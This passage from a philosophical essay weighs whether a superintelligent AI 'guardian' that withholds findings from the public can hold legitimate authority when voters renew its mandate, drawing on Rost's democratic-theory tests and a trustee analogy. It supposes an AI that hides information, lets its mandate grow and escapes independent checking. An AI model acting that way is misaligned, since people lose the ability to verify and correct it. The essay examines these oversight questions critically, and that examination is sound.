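| Resilience: can the rest of the system survive its failure? | Structural failure that better design might fix | Better, if other people hold some of the knowledge |

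So a guardian that withheld only understandable findings would do better than Rost's case on several tests, provided that it let someone see them. If no one else could see the findings, it would make little practical difference that people could have understood them. Rost also expects the guardian's mandate to grow, even without bad intentions. Legislatures might give it more work because it performs so well, a crisis might draw it into new areas, and the limits of its job might be unclear from the start.

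Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so a critic could object that a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass on accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that failing a test should disqualify one, and he admits that real institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly. Someone who thinks a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe outweighs some domination could accept all his findings and still vote to renew.

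### The premise that divides the two sides

The best case for renewal begins with the fact that any result binds people who didn't want it. If 55 per cent vote to keep the guardian, the other 45 per cent have to live under it, and if 55 per cent vote to end it, the rest lose protection they may think essential. No result can satisfy both groups, but an equal vote favours neither. People can also authorise a job without knowing everything it will involve, as they do when they elect a government that keeps military secrets. Those voting on the guardian know in general terms what it withholds, they have a chance to end its mandate, and the young will get their turn to vote. If a large majority renewed the mandate at several elections, under rules that nearly everyone accepted, it is hard to say what more anyone could ask for.

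Opponents would answer that even if the vote is fair among citizens, it is unfair between them and the guardian, which has decided what they may all know about the question. They could add that whoever releases a plague is the one imposing it, not the people who voted to end the guardian. An elected government with military secrets is also different, since judges, opposition politicians and officials of other agencies can read some of those secrets and object. If only the guardian can tell whether it has kept to its mandate, people have approved limits that they have no way to enforce.

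Both sides can agree that secrecy is sometimes necessary, that people may vote for it, and that most voters are ignorant in any election. They disagree about whether authority lasts as long as its holder keeps to the limits people set, or only as long as someone independent can check whether it does.

Two guardians could have the same mandate, behave equally honestly and each win 60 per cent of the vote. One lets a board with members from opposing parties read its files and report any breach, while the other lets nobody read them. If a guardian needs only to keep to its limits to have authority, both have the same authority, although only the first can prove it. If people must also be able to check that it keeps to them, the second has no right to rule, even though it has never done anything wrong.

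The same disagreement can arise over a family trustee. Suppose she spends exactly what the will allows on the children's schooling, but burns every receipt. She had the right to make each payment, so her authority can't depend entirely on the records. But most people would also say that the family doesn't have to keep her on, and that she wrongs them by destroying the records they would use to check her. The family can still appoint another trustee and look at the bank statements. It is harder to say what people owe a guardian they can neither replace nor check.
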